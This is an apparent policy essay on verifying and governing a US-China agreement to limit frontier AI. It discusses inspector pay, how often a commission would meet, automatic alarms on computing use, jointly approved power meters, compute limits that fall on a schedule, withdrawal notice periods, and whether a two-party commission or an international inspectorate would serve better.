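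Skilled inspectors would be expensive. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to pay more. Employing 200 inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) projected that a single leading training run in 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It would be harder to stop inspectors from going easy on a company they hoped to work for.

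AI capabilities also change within months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work. The physical side of AI changes more slowly and is in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. Rules about chips may therefore last for years, while rules about what models can do would need constant revision.

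### How long a concern would wait

The Standing Consultative Commission met about every six months. If a commission holds a session every *T* months and a concern can arise at any time, the average wait for the *n*th session is

(*n* − ½) × *T*.

If *T* is six, that gives three months for the first session and nine for the second. The second session matters because delegates often need instructions from their governments before they can answer a new question.

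OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year after March 2023. No later model has stayed there for much more than three months. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. At that pace, the lead would change five or six times during an average wait for the second session.

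Individual companies move at a similar speed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, as Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* reported. TecAdmin dates the models' successors to 9 and 17 November, 69 and 75 days after the respective launches. If a government became worried about Fable 5.1 on its launch day, Anthropic could easily have replaced the model before the first session.

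Release dates make AI development look somewhat faster than it is. Sullivan points out that many releases are cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model, and that the intervals between new flagships changed little during 2026. Some concerns also outlast the model that prompted them. A hidden data centre is still there nine months later, and a company's careless testing may carry over to its next model.

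Delay can do permanent harm when the concern is a dangerous capability, because anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026 have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. If a commission took nine months to discuss a new capability, comparable open-weight models might be on thousands of computers before it finished.

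The parties would have to meet about every five weeks to bring the average wait for a second session down to seven weeks. The United States and China scheduled the first two rounds of their dialogue 68 days apart. If they kept to that interval, a party with a new concern would wait an average of 34 days for the first session and 102 days for the second.

### Staff and meetings between sessions

Most questions would not have to wait if technical staff could discuss them at any time. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups, which would include people from industry. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The Center for American Progress also recommends a regular working group,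 beginning with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase that Chinese state television used.

Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The agreement has lasted since 1998, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 and they did not resume until April 2024. Permanent staff would save time when both governments wanted to talk, but could not make either government talk.

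Brookings wants only a modest technical exchange. For that purpose, a large staff might be a burden, because it would look for commitments to administer and alarm politicians who never agreed to any. The risk seems worth taking for a small team, because engineers who had already agreed on what "training run" means would be useful if leaders ever decided to limit one.

A right to call extra meetings would also help, though a government can postpone a session indefinitely, as Russia did under New START. A firmer clause might automatically schedule the meeting for ten days after a request and require that the name of any absent party be published. It would also need to cap requests so that a hostile government couldn't use them to harass the other side.

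### Alarms that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody would have to accuse a powerful country or its ally. Reluctance to make such accusations has left challenge inspections of chemical sites unused. A network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and inspectors would follow up anything unusual.

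Such a system would raise many false alarms. Suppose it watches 20,000 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules, and it flags nine of those ten along with 1 per cent of the innocent sites. Inspectors would have about 200 false alarms and nine real violations, with no obvious way to tell them apart. Companies and governments would soon resent the visits, and careful violators would learn to stay just below the threshold for being flagged.

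A graduated response would make this more tolerable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that any international body for AI would have to specify what it certifies, what triggers closer scrutiny and how its response escalates. A first alarm might lead only to a request for electricity records, which would clear most innocent sites. Inspectors would then visit only the sites that remained unexplained. The suspected country could still refuse them entry, but the refusal would itself be a breach, and nobody would need secret intelligence to prove it.

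### Evidence that both sides can use

If a government fears exposing its sources, as the United States did over the 9M729 missile, a small panel of specialists acceptable to both sides could examine its evidence in private and report only whether it supported the accusation. But the accuser would have to trust the panel members not to leak, and the accused would have to accept a finding without seeing the evidence. In a serious dispute, at least one of them would probably refuse.

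Evidence that the parties produce together avoids much of this difficulty. If both governments had approved the same power meter, either could file a complaint based on its readings without revealing a source. Building such meters is therefore useful to diplomats as well as inspectors, but a government that might later be accused has to cooperate before any dispute begins.

### Rules that can keep up

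Any fixed limit on computing power will slowly become less effective. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every eight months, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³ to stop a model of the same ability.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let the parties change its limits after it took effect. It would give power over the agreement to an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, because fewer governments can agree on changes faster. But a government that benefits from an outdated limit has reason to block a new one. Legislators may also object to officials tightening a country's obligations without a vote.

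The Mexican–American water commission, which treats silence as approval, suggests a way around the first problem. An AI agreement could go further and lower its limit on a fixed schedule unless both governments voted to stop, so that delay would no longer favour the party that wanted a loose rule. Governments would need to be very confident in their forecasts to sign this, since lowering the limit too fast would ban harmless models.

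### When to review the agreement and how to leave it

Governments may be more willing to accept strict limits if they know how the limits will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a single country to leave.

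Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Everyone would know when that period ended, but companies could use that knowledge to stockpile chips and lobby in preparation for the limits possibly lapsing. A council of experts could instead decide whether AI had become safe enough. But its members might disagree with governments about which risks matter, and a government that fears unemployment more than rogue AI would not want to let them decide.

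A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, reasoning that members need time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. A shorter notice period would make the agreement easier to join but also easier to abandon. Governments may also dispute whether the circumstances were extraordinary enough, as they still do over North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

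If the commission met every six months and a government could give notice at any time, a four-month notice period would have a one-in-three chance of passing without an ordinary session. The agreement should therefore require a meeting as soon as a government gives notice, while it can still change its mind.

### A two-party commission or an inspectorate

A commission of only American and Chinese delegates would be quicker to set up than a multilateral one. The two countries could keep sensitive discussions between themselves, and would not need to persuade dozens of other governments before changing a definition. They could also exchange inspectors without creating an international agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that under the INF Treaty, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while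 Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The United States and China could post inspectors at each other's largest data centres in much the same way.

But the two countries do not own all the world's chips, and they would have no right to inspect a data centre in the Gulf or south-east Asia. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China alone stopped advancing, others would catch up in a couple of years. The two rivals may also dismiss each other's findings as propaganda. An inspectorate would be able to handle both problems better, and it could watch many sites continuously, which delegates cannot do.

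An AI inspectorate would need others to enforce its findings. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran had broken its nuclear commitments. The agency then had to rely on the UN Security Council for sanctions, and the United States badly weakened the deal that followed by leaving it in 2018. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the chemical weapons inspectorate opened no official investigation. An AI inspectorate would deal mainly with the world's two most powerful countries and could do little if either defied it.

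Whether an agreement needs inspectors as well as a commission depends on what it requires. If governments only exchange testing methods and discuss incidents, a small commission with technical staff is enough, and inspectors would have almost nothing to inspect. If the agreement limits chips or training runs, delegates alone would not be enough, because neither government would accept the other's figures on something so valuable.

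The draft treaty combines a council of governments with an inspectorate. Belfield proposes building an international agency in stages, beginning with joint work among the AI safety institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. Countries that joined would get access to advanced chips. That incentive would work on most countries but perhaps not on China, which makes some of its own chips and already does without many American ones. Chinese leaders could also see an agency that began among American allies as an attempt to preserve an American lead, much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology.

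Starting with a US–China commission would avoid giving that impression. Its technical staff could agree on definitions, test meters at one data centre in each country, and draw up a register of new chips. If that worked, an inspectorate could take over the equipment and admit other governments. If the two countries could not agree on how to count the chips in a single building, they would at least learn this before either accepted a limit that depended on the count.
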